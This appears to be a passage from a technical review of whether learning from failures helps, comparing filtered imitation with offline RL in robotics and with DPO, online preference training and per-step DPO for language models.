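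Filtering can lower scores, as it did on some datasets for the benchmark's kitchen task, in which a robot arm has to do several chores in sequence. In one small dataset, every human demonstration completes all the chores. Imitating only the top 10% of the data cut the score from 65.0 to 4.0 because the filter discarded good examples. In another dataset, only some demonstrations do the right chores in sequence, and filtering raised the score from 38.0 to 66.0. In a third, none do, and filtering lowered the score from 51.5 to 40.0. CQL's published scores on the three datasets were 43.8, 49.8 and 51.0, so some form of imitation matched or beat it on each, but a developer would have had to know whether to filter.

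Stitching should matter most in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal by combining parts of routes from different recordings. Filtered imitation, which here kept every successful episode, scored below CQL's published results on the small and medium mazes but above them on the two large-maze datasets, with 28.0 and 34.3 against 15.8 and 14.9. When Emmons and colleagues ran CQL themselves, it scored zero on all the medium and large mazes, even though it can stitch in theory.

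Their own goal-conditioned cloning had the highest average score across the mazes, 53.5. It trains on every episode, including failures, and treats a place the robot later reached as the goal it had been given. An episode that failed to reach one place can therefore correctly demonstrate how to reach another. This is still imitation, but it uses information that filtering for success would discard.

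### Scarce data and late rewards

Strict filters need a lot of data. *Decision Transformer* also tested four Atari games, using 500,000 of the 50 million recorded steps. Cloning all of this data beat cloning the top 10% on all four games. On Pong, where 100 is a professional player's score, cloning the top 10% scored 2.5, the top 40% scored 72.7, and all of the data scored 85.2. CQL scored 111.9.

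Filtering did much better in a small puzzle called Key-to-Door. The agent earns a reward for reaching a door in the third room, but only if it picked up a key in the first. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time, so 1,000 random episodes contain about 30 successes. Cloning only those successes produced a policy that succeeded 69.9% of the time, which rose to 95.1% with 10,000 episodes. CQL succeeded about 13% of the time with either amount of data, because it has to carry the value of the key backward through many steps in which nothing relevant happens.

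The same weakness appeared when the experimenters withheld all the reward in a running task until the end of the episode. CQL's score on the medium-expert data fell from 111.0 to 9.0. A filter on total reward selects the same episodes no matter when the reward arrives, and imitating those episodes scored 102.6.

### Noisy recordings against expert ones

Kumar and colleagues first tested their theory on 10-by-10 grids. One grid had a single critical square, another had several, and in a cliff walk every square was critical. Cloning did best with recordings of the optimal policy from the usual starting positions. Offline RL did much better than cloning when the recorded policy had started elsewhere, and its lead grew as they added more random play to the data.

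They then moved to a simulated robot arm that works from camera images on tasks such as opening a drawer and grasping what is inside. A script supplied the expert demonstrations. A noisier version of the script, whose recordings included failed attempts, supplied an equal amount of other data. These were the success rates:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
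|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the data. On the last task, replacing cloning with CQL added 9 points and replacing expert data with noisy data added another 62.

The main comparison omits an obvious alternative, cloning only the successful noisy episodes, some of which presumably show the arm recovering from errors. So the experiment is good evidence that noisy data can be more useful than clean data, but it doesn't establish how much of the gain depended on the failed episodes.

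Results were mixed on other tasks. Trained on human demonstrations for Adroit, a simulated hand, tuned CQL beat cloning at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), lost at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%), and was about even at turning a pen. Neither method succeeded at moving an object to a target. In the medium AntMaze, the two were about even when the expert data came from the usual starting points, but CQL led by 67.0% to 55.2% when the starting points were more varied. In the large maze, both methods nearly always failed. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

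### How much depends on tuning

Kumar and colleagues reported results for CQL on expert data before and after tuning. Across the eleven comparisons with cloning, untuned CQL did worse than cloning in nine, tied in one and did better in one. After tuning, it did better in eight, worse in two and tied in one. Someone who ran CQL with its default settings would have concluded that offline RL is worse than imitation.

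The tuning required no trials in the simulator. When the estimated values became extremely negative, a sign of overfitting, the experimenters regularized the value network by randomly switching off some of its units during training. When the estimates looked stable, they used a different regularizer to make better use of the network's capacity. They also gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best checkpoint from all of training, so the reversal didn't come from neglecting the baseline.

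In other comparisons the baseline may well be too weak. Researchers usually decide when to stop supervised training by watching the error on held-out examples, but this is a poor guide in control tasks. Emmons and colleagues found settings with nearly identical held-out error whose returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built a robot benchmark whose scripted demonstrations resemble human movement. Success rates generally held up or kept rising long after the held-out error had started to grow, and stopping at the lowest error would have given a much weaker policy. On two tasks, more data from the same source even lowered success slightly. A network four times as large didn't remove the effect. Park and Levine tentatively suggest that an overfitted policy stays in familiar states because it closely follows the nearest recorded movement.

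Filtered cloning also requires tuning how strict the filter is. On the medium-replay data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, loosening the filter from the top 10% to the top 40% lowered the score from 70.6 to 31.0.

### Filtering actions instead of episodes

Advantage-filtered cloning uses a value function to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, and imitates only the actions whose estimated advantage is positive. A softer version imitates every action with weight exp(βA), where A is the advantage and β sets how sharply the weights favor higher-advantage actions. Neither version has a negative gradient, but the bad data still matter because they help train the value function.

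Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, tested how much noise this approach can tolerate. They recorded many policies at different stages of training and mixed the recordings into nine datasets per task. The noisiest dataset that still contained expert play had 100,000 expert samples and 6.5 million poor ones. Plain cloning often failed even on the cleanest mixture. Cloning with the action filter could still learn expert-level policies from the noisy data in benchmark tasks, once the researchers had fixed a problem with the training batches.

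The value function typically gave more than half of the samples a negative advantage, and in some cases 90%. The filter therefore kept few examples in each training batch, which made the updates erratic. The remedy was to sample actions with high estimated advantages more often. Many estimates were also close to zero, so whether the filter kept those actions depended on random error.

The exponential weights were hard to set. Of nine variants, the one with the highest return on a walking task (4,509) got only 26 on a hopping task, where the best variant got 3,622. Grigsby and Qi used the yes-or-no filter for the rest of their experiments.

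In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked whether poor value estimates explain the disappointing results of offline RL. They trained value functions and used each one to weight the cloning of recorded actions, to choose the best of several actions sampled from a cloned policy, or to adjust the policy's actions to raise their estimated value, with a cloning term to keep them near the data. They found that the choice among these three methods often mattered more than how the values were learned. Across 15,488 training runs, adjusting the actions matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task with exploratory data, it scored 191, against 99 for weighted cloning and 140 for choosing the best of several samples, all with the same kind of value function.

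They give three reasons why weighted cloning is weak. First, it can only blend actions that are already in the data. Second, a few examples can dominate, since a weight of e¹⁰ is about 3,000 times as large as e². Third, every weight is positive, so training can raise the likelihood of every recorded action, including the bad ones. This would do no harm if the data covered every possible action, because the probabilities have to sum to one. But with continuous movements a state rarely occurs twice, and a large enough network can memorize the single action recorded in each one, whatever its weight, which turns weighted cloning back into plain cloning. A filter that removes the bad actions entirely avoids this problem if its judgments are right.

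Park and colleagues also found that further training with live interaction mainly improved the policy in states it visited itself, while its accuracy on states like the recorded ones often barely changed. In a test on two tasks, adding noise to an expert's actions made the actions worse but generally made the data more useful, because it covered more states. This supports Kumar and colleagues' result with noisy scripts.

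### Robots since 2025

Much recent work uses *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers first pre-train these models on a large scale, as they do chatbots, and then usually fine-tune them on demonstrations.

Filtered imitation remains a strong baseline for these models. In *Back on Track* (2026), fine-tuning all 3.3 billion parameters of a VLA model on its own successful attempts raised its average success rate from 65.2% to 78.2%. The paper's own method, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a learned simulator to correct it during a task, reached 80.9%. The paper also tested two offline RL methods that train replacement policies, and notes that one of them, implicit Q-learning, can end up close to cloning the flawed attempts. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026)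 warns more generally that data from robots in ordinary use has sparse rewards and haphazard coverage, which can make value estimates unreliable.

The most direct comparison on real robots favors using all the data. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A value function rates each recorded action, and the model learns to reproduce the action with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. In use, the model always gets the positive label, so it learns from bad actions without learning to produce them by default. This suits VLA models that generate continuous movements, because policy-gradient methods are awkward to apply when the probability of a movement is hard to compute.

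On a folding task with the same robot data, this method completed far more items per hour than weighted cloning or a version of PPO. Weighted cloning succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. The comparison is imperfect because the labelled model had also used advantage labels in pre-training, unlike the weighted-cloning model. In a separate test, the experimenters arranged shirts so that the robot often folded them with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, it folded them correctly 97% of the time.

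*OGPO* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) splits recordings wherever the gripper opens or closes and grades each segment, so a failed episode can still supply successful segments. The method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on simulated tasks and recovered better when the experimenters disturbed the robot partway through. The paper calls the method offline RL, but its policy update combines exponentially weighted cloning with ordinary imitation of successful demonstrations. The gain therefore came from finer grading, without any negative gradient.

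*Failing Forward* (2026) trains one action generator on successes and another on failures, with a shared backbone. When the robot chooses its movements, the failure generator is used as negative guidance to steer the robot away from failed behavior. This raised success rates on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Other researchers, according to *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026), have extracted useful segments from failed demonstrations and added them to the imitation data.

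Methods that can keep collecting new attempts during training have a further advantage. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that PPO makes VLA models much more robust in unfamiliar conditions than supervised fine-tuning does, but requires far more training resources. As in the comparison of GRPO with RFT, the two methods differ in where their data comes from as well as in how they use failures.

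### What carries over to language models

The tests with delayed rewards are probably the closest match to training with a verifier, which usually gives one grade at the end of a long answer. They suggest that filtering whole answers should be hard to beat with a value function, which must divide credit for the grade among several thousand tokens. GRPO and DPO avoid this difficulty because they also grade whole answers, so CQL's collapse isn't evidence against them.

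The Atari and kitchen results also seem likely to carry over to language models, because a strict filter on a small dataset leaves too little to learn from in any domain. But language-model developers can often fix this by sampling more answers, which takes far less work than having a robot fold another 600 shirts.

The best-performing method in Park and colleagues' study has no direct equivalent for text. A robot can move its arm slightly further left if the value function assigns that action a higher value, but words are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps. Choosing the best of several samples does work for text, and language-model developers already do it.

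The sizes of the gaps are unlikely to transfer to language models. D4RL policies are trained from scratch on the recordings alone, so they can fail in situations the recordings don't cover. A pretrained language model starts with some ability to handle most situations, and so does a VLA model, which may be why fine-tuning only on successes worked so well in *Back on Track*.

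## Experiments with preference data

In a preference dataset, each prompt comes with two answers and a label that marks the better one. This makes it fairly easy to test what the worse answer adds. A developer can train one model to imitate only the preferred answers and another on the contrast within each pair, using the same prompts and starting model for both.

Imitation did about as well as contrast when the model already tended to write answers that earned a high reward. It also came close on some tests when the preferred answers were much better than the model's own. Contrast helped most when good answers were rare, and it could improve a model even when both answers in each pair came from weaker models.

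### When the best answers are rare

Tajwar and colleagues began with a problem small enough that they knew every reward exactly. The model reads one token and writes ten, each from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward is the average of the ten tokens' rewards. In one version, the reference model rarely writes the tokens with the highest rewards. In the other, those tokens are roughly the ones it writes most often.

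The most informative comparison tested imitation of the best of several recorded answers with and without a term that lowered the probability of dispreferred answers. The method with this term did much better in both versions. It also matched IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between preferred and dispreferred answers instead of an ever wider one. But when the best tokens were already common, imitation weighted by reward came closer to IPO. On a simpler problem with one-token answers, plain best-of-n imitation beat IPO, possibly because there were so few possible answers.

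They then used preference pairs to train language models to write answers of a certain length, which let them measure the true reward during training. In the first task, shorter was always better. In the second, the best length was the dataset's average, 203. The third task rewarded short answers again, but they truncated 95% of the dataset's answers to random, mostly short lengths, so the data no longer resembled the model's own writing.

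| Task | Best answers under the reference model | DPO compared with imitation | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | Rare | Much better | Helped |
| Average length | Common | About equal | Little |
| Minimum length, skewed data | Rare | Much better | Helped more |

The experiments varied the freshness of samples by changing how many answers PPO sampled before it began updating the model, from 64 to 256. Reusing samples was less harmful than using stale ones. PPO could train on each batch eight times without doing worse. Imitating the best samples worked better with two passes than with one, but many more passes made results worse.

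The same pattern appeared on more realistic data. DPO improved a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model more than imitation did on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training, and did the same for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset with answers from many models. In both cases a separate reward model judged the outputs in place of humans. Preferred answers tend to be longer than those the reference model usually writes, so real preference data probably resembles the tasks where the best answers are rare.

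Their rule is that imitation can be enough if the best answers are already likely under the reference model and the data cover them. Otherwise, negative examples and fresh samples each help, and they help more together. On the two tasks where the best answers were rare, an online version of DPO did best, beating ordinary DPO, PPO and repeated imitation of fresh samples. Online DPO samples several answers from the current model, ranks them with a reward model and trains on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked answers. On the average-length task, all the methods did about equally well.

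The rule is hard to apply in advance because a developer rarely knows what the best answers look like. Sampling from the reference model shows whether it ever writes answers that a grader likes, but the best answer in a hundred samples may be far from the best possible.

### What happens to the probabilities

Tajwar and colleagues also measured how training changed the probability of each answer in a pair:

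| Training | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, both datasets | Rose | Rose |
| DPO, Pythia on AlpacaFarm | Fell | Fell further |
| DPO, Mistral on UltraFeedback | Rose | Fell |

Imitation made the rejected answers more likely even though they weren't in its training data. Two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic and much of their wording, so raising the probability of one tends to raise the probability of the other. As a result, imitation hardly widened the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers, while DPO widened it on both datasets.

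The difference between the two DPO runs probably comes from the pairs. On AlpacaFarm, the reference model wrote both answers. On UltraFeedback, the two answers often came from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so they were easier to tell apart. This difference would be expected from Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement, since the risk of displacement is greatest for similar pairs. Model size may also matter, because Mistral is the larger model. In the ten-token problem, IPO raised the probability of the preferred answers when there were few prompts but lowered it when there were many.

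DPO beat imitation on AlpacaFarm even though it lowered the probability of the preferred answers. A drop in that probability therefore does not by itself show that training failed, but it does mean that the improvement came from answers outside the data, which nobody had graded.

A common precaution is to add a term to the DPO loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested weights from 0.01 to 0.5 for it. At 0.5, the term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. A weight of 0.03 gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat quality. At that weight, the term would start at about 6% of the DPO loss.

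### Learning from two weak answers

Filtered imitation has nothing useful to copy if every answer in the data is worse than the model's own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether pairs of such answers can still help. They removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, and trained two Llama models on what was left. In a second experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of its 3B sibling. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks:

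| Model and data | Before | Imitation of preferred answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, weak pairs | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weak pairs | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own answers over 3B's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The gains from DPO were small, but imitating the same preferred answers lowered the score every time. In the last experiment, reversing the labels so that the 8B model learned to prefer its sibling's answers lowered its score to 63.2. The improvement therefore depended on which answers were labeled as preferred, not just on training with DPO.

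A simpler experiment counted the bold section headings in answers from Llama 3.2 3B, which normally writes 5.9 per answer. Imitating answers with three headings lowered the count to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favored three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing those pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs in which both answers had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

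So a contrast between two answers can show which direction to change in, but not how far. Imitation also overshot, though by much less: training on answers with nine headings raised the count to 24.6. This experiment counted more headings as better, but if the pairs had favored slightly longer or more polite answers, few people would want answers that overshot this way.

### Why the contrast can help

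Geng and colleagues prove that weak pairs can improve a stronger model in logistic regression, where a classifier amounts to a direction in space. In their setup, its accuracy is 1 − angle/180°, where the angle is measured from the true direction. Two teachers label random points, and training makes the student prefer the better teacher's labels. Where the teachers agree, the two parts of the update cancel. On average, the student's direction therefore changes in proportion to

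u_c − u_r

where u_c and u_r are vectors of length one along the directions of the better and worse teacher. The better teacher is closer to the truth, so this difference always has a part that points toward the truth, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of it consists of the teachers' errors.

Suppose the student is right 79.5% of the time and the teachers 66.7% and 59.7%. Imitating the better teacher would eventually bring the student down to 66.7%. If the teachers' errors lie in the same direction and are unrelated to the student's, they nearly cancel in the subtraction, and the right amount of contrastive training brings the student to 88.5%. If the teachers' errors are also unrelated to each other, the student can reach only 79.6%, and training more than about twice as long as it takes to get there leaves it worse than at the start.

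This example suggests that a good pair of teachers should make similar mistakes, with one making fewer. Geng and colleagues took both models in each pair from the same family, so the two probably shared many errors.

### Weak pairs at full scale

Geng and colleagues also tried weak pairs in a full training recipe. Tülu 3 is an openly documented set of models whose preference data uses answers from many strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge. They kept the roughly 271,000 prompts in that data but replaced the preferred answers with ones from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected answers with ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They needed no judge because they always treated the larger model's answer as better. Training on these pairs raised the fine-tuned 8B model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. In the original recipe, GPT-4o's grading alone had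 cost about $10,000.

These teachers were weak on average, but not on every task. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the student's initial 31.2, so the student may have improved there by learning from a model that was better at math. Instruction following is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the student already scored 71.3 to Qwen's 64.0, and training still raised its score to 78.6.

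Not every pair helped. The student got worse when the preferred answers came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B version, and the probabilities it gave to both answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so training taught it to avoid good behavior.

Results on other models have been mixed. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on pairs that favored a 7B search model's outputs over those of its 3B version, and the student's score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, fell by 1.3 points. The paper's tentative explanation is that the two teachers had trained on tasks of different difficulty and adapted differently. In the logistic regression example, this would correspond to teachers whose errors don't cancel.

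*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found much smaller effects when training small models. Most gains, averaged over several pairs of teachers, were between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points. On OLMo2-1B-SFT with its own original prompts, the average fell by 0.1 points. In one comparison, combining answers from several pairs of teachers produced a gain of 0.79 points, compared with an average of 0.55 for a single pair.

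One reason for the variation may be that a difference between two models doesn't guarantee a difference between two particular answers. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) therefore separates the gap between the models from the quality gap within each pair. In the data from *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, the larger teacher was more accurate in all seven teacher pairs, but one response had the right final answer and the other a wrong one only 18% to 24% of the time. The principle that weak pairs can help has held up, but other experiments have not always shown gains as large as those in the Tülu experiment.

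### How good the preferred answer has to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO's performance depends largely on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on the rejected ones. This seems to be the opposite of what Geng and colleagues concluded, though both groups trained the same Tülu 3 starting model. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then varied which two they paired. The starting model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2.

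| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Second best | 33.6 |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9 |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8 |

Improving the preferred answer from second worst to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved the score by only 2.9. Better preferred answers also widen the gap between the two answers in a pair, so a further experiment separated the two effects. Better preferred answers added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only about 1 point when the preferred answers were held constant.

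The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairs of Qwen models and found that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers helped only until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Beyond that, making the rejected answers worse made little difference. Pan and colleagues may have worked mostly with gaps above that level, although the studies measured quality on different scales. Even the weakest pairing in the table doubled the starting model's score.

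The two papers disagree about how much the quality of the preferred answers matters. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit once those answers came from a model as good as the student. However, their result is an average over 11 benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues saw their largest effect on one, AlpacaEval 2. When Pan and colleagues used the best preferred answers instead of the second-worst, scores rose by only 1.1 points on grade-school mathematics and 0.9 on instruction following. The papers also differ in what counts as a weak answer. Training on Geng and colleagues' pairs from the two small Qwen models brought the student to 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same score as Pan and colleagues' best pairs produced. Much of UltraFeedback dates from 2023, so answers from a small 2024 model may not have been poor by comparison.

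Pan and colleagues' own formula allows DPO to go far beyond its preferred answers. With unlimited data and independently drawn answers, they show that the DPO loss is lowest at

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. They point out that if β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this policy is just π_w, and training can do no better than match the preferred answers. But β is usually 0.1 or less, which raises the ratio to the tenth power or higher. Suppose 1% of the preferred answers are excellent, 49% fair and 50% poor, while for the rejected answers and the reference model the shares are 0.1%, 24.9% and 75%. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives an excellent answer more than 99.9% of the time.

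Real training won't get that far, because a finite dataset contains few excellent answers and the ratio for them is mostly guesswork. The formula still shows how pairs of mostly mediocre answers can favor an answer better than either, as Geng and colleagues observed. The formula is also consistent with the 81 headings, since nothing in the data corrected the model's estimate for answers with that many headings.

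Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that a DPO step never changes the probability of an answer missing from the data. This can't be right for an ordinary language model, because its answer probabilities must sum to one and depend on shared parameters. If the theorem held, training on weak pairs could never make a model more likely to give better answers than the ones in those pairs.

### When contrast turns back into imitation

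When the preferred answers stay fixed and the rejected ones are newly sampled from the current policy, DPO is nearly the same as imitation. Early in training, DPO gives all pairs about equal weight, so the negative part of the update is the average of ∇log π(y) over the model's own samples. That average is zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected update in REINFORCE. This leaves imitation of the preferred answers, plus a weak pull toward the reference model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of this result for a similar method with a linear loss.

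Pan and colleagues tested the prediction using the best UltraFeedback answers. Imitation scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO with rejected answers freshly sampled from the current model scored 37.6. So a negative gradient does little if the rejected answers aren't selected for being bad.

Imitating the best answers also nearly matched ordinary DPO with the worst answers as negatives, which scored 36.5. But imitation trailed DPO on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 57.1 to 62.2. It also trailed on instruction following, where it scored 74.1, compared with 77.4 for DPO and 74.3 for the starting model.

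This near tie on chat quality differs from the clear advantage for DPO that Tajwar and colleagues found. On AlpacaFarm, their preferred answers were only the better of two samples from the reference model, so imitating them could improve the model only a little. Geng and colleagues likewise found that imitation helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and helped more the stronger that model was. Tajwar and colleagues' UltraFeedback result is harder to explain this way, because many of the preferred answers there came from strong models too. The studies also used different base models, graders and ways of selecting answers.

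### Fresh answers without fresh labels

Online methods usually train a reward model on the stored pairs and use it to grade new samples from the policy. In an early test of how much this helps, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran the same IPO loss on stored pairs and on fresh pairs labelled by a learned preference model. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, training on fresh pairs generally gave better answers on all four datasets.

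To test whether fresh pairs worked better only because they covered a wider range of answers, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them. With the contrastive loss, this did little better on most datasets than training on the original stored pairs. When they trained the model to imitate only the better answer in each pair, fresh samples again usually did better than the stored data, but the shuffled data now did about as well as fresh samples. Imitation seemed to depend mainly on which answers the data contained, while the contrastive loss also depended on when the model was trained on them. This makes sense if a negative example is most useful while the model still produces it.

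Tang and colleagues also found that models trained on stored pairs got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones without getting better at writing. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. As the model's KL divergence from its starting point grew, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while its win rate peaked and then fell. With GRPO and a learned reward model, reward and win rate rose together throughout the run. At small KL divergences, however, DPO had the higher win rate, so Tang and colleagues' finding that online training performs better at a given KL divergence didn't hold early in training.

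The advantage of online training is puzzling because the reward model learned from the same pairs. Passing the data through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any, and sampling new answers adds no new human labels. Swamy and colleagues show that any policy can serve as a reward model if an answer's reward is its log-probability, and that the policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy is then the original policy. If policies and reward models can represent the same functions, and training always finds the optimum, then fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning gives the same result as fitting the policy to the pairs directly. With some further assumptions, this also holds for DPO. Both methods use the rejected answers, so the theorem doesn't cover imitating the preferred answers alone.

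In practice the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss with the same settings throughout. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model chose the best and worst as a pair. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

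| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on stored pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so its advantage didn't come simply from more samples. Online DPO also outperformed ordinary DPO when all the stored answers came from the starting model, so the improvement didn't depend on diverse preference data. Both methods had the same penalty for moving away from the reference model. The researchers accept that poor coverage, which Song and colleagues emphasize, contributes to the gap, but argue that it can't explain all of it.

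Their own explanation is that a good judge is simpler than a good writer, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. They give the example of a maze, where you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you have to know which way to turn at every junction. DPO has to learn the whole writing policy from the pairs. The online method first learns a simple judge, then considers only the much smaller set of policies that do well under some simple judge.

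A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. A separate reward model also predicted held-out preferences better than a policy trained on the same data and used as a scorer.

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the summaries were two words long, and online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another, the reward was the overlap with a human-written summary that the model couldn't see, so a perfect judge would need to know that summary. Online training scored 0.352 in that test, and DPO scored 0.354.

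Both results fit the prediction, but they also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs may cover them well enough. In the overlap test, a reward model without access to the hidden summary will give inaccurate grades, and training on inaccurate grades should not help under any theory.

Online training's advantage should disappear with enough preference data, because the pairs would then determine the best policy directly. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the summarization data, and online training kept a steady lead of 10 to 12 points. They conclude that learning to write summaries directly from the pairs would probably take far more data than the full dataset contains.

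## Experiments with fixed sets of correct and incorrect reasoning

Researchers have collected fixed sets of worked solutions to mathematics problems, sorted them with a verifier that checks only the final answer, and compared training on the correct solutions alone with training that also used the incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions often helped, but not when training simply penalized them from beginning to end. Some recent studies improved results by training models to imitate the incorrect solutions.

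### Self-written solutions

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems and solutions in the style of two datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on growing amounts of this data. Test error fell slowly with the number of synthetic problems, D, roughly as D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH. Doubling D therefore removes about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

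For RFT, the fine-tuned DeepSeek model wrote 100 solutions to each of the same problems, and the experimenters trained the original model on up to four different correct solutions per problem. This worked about as well as fine-tuning on twice as many synthetic problems. Part of the gain came from having several solutions per problem, but training on even one self-written solution per problem worked better than training on the one from GPT-4 or Gemini. The original model already gave the self-written solutions a higher probability, so it probably had less to memorize to fit them.

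This stopped working when the experimenters kept adding solutions without adding problems. As they increased the number of solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, the error levelled off, and on GSM8K it rose.

### Correct answers that contain bad steps

Setlur and colleagues blame steps that checking the final answer can't catch. In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much, so she still needs $5. A solution the model wrote correctly adds the gifts to get $45, then doubles 100 to get 200 for no reason. It ignores the 200, halves 100 to get 50, and reaches the right answer. The solution passes the filter, so imitating it makes the doubling more likely along with the other steps. On another problem, the model might use the result of such a step.

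To test this explanation, they collected more steps of this kind, after which the fine-tuned model usually went wrong, and inserted them into solutions that still reached the correct answer. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the fine-tuned model that RFT was supposed to improve on, and often wrote more such steps. The inserted steps were more common than natural ones would be, so the size of the drop in performance isn't typical. But every example had passed the filter, so this is good evidence that a model imitating filtered solutions can learn mistakes even when their final answers are correct.

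### Finding the first bad step

Setlur and colleagues tried ordinary DPO on correct solutions paired with randomly chosen incorrect ones from the fine-tuned model. It did no better than fine-tuning alone, even after they tuned β, and its results got worse as they added problems to the training data. One likely reason is that ordinary DPO also penalizes the correct steps at the start of a failed solution.

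They had more success with per-step DPO, a method that builds on earlier work:

1. Sample eight incorrect solutions to each problem from the fine-tuned model.
2. After each step of an incorrect solution, let the model write several new completions, and estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from there.
3. Find the first step with the lowest estimate, and cut the solution off right after it.
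4. Run DPO with a correct solution as the preferred answer and the shortened one as the rejected answer.

If completions succeed 60% of the time after step 1, 55% after step 2 and 0% after steps 3 and 4, the rejected answer ends with step 3, and the later steps are not used in training.

The estimate in step 2 is the chance that at least one of five completions succeeds, which is 1 − (1−p)⁵ if each succeeds with probability p. This is 97% for p = 0.5, 41% for p = 0.1 and 5% for p = 0.01. The estimate therefore stays high after a detour from which the model recovers half the time, but falls close to zero after a step that nearly always ruins the solution.

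Per-step DPO matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems, while RFT matched fine-tuning on twice as many. Per-step DPO also raised pass@5, so it wasn't just making the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. The factor of eight doesn't account for computation. With six steps per solution and five completions per step, the procedure needs at least 240 completions for each problem.

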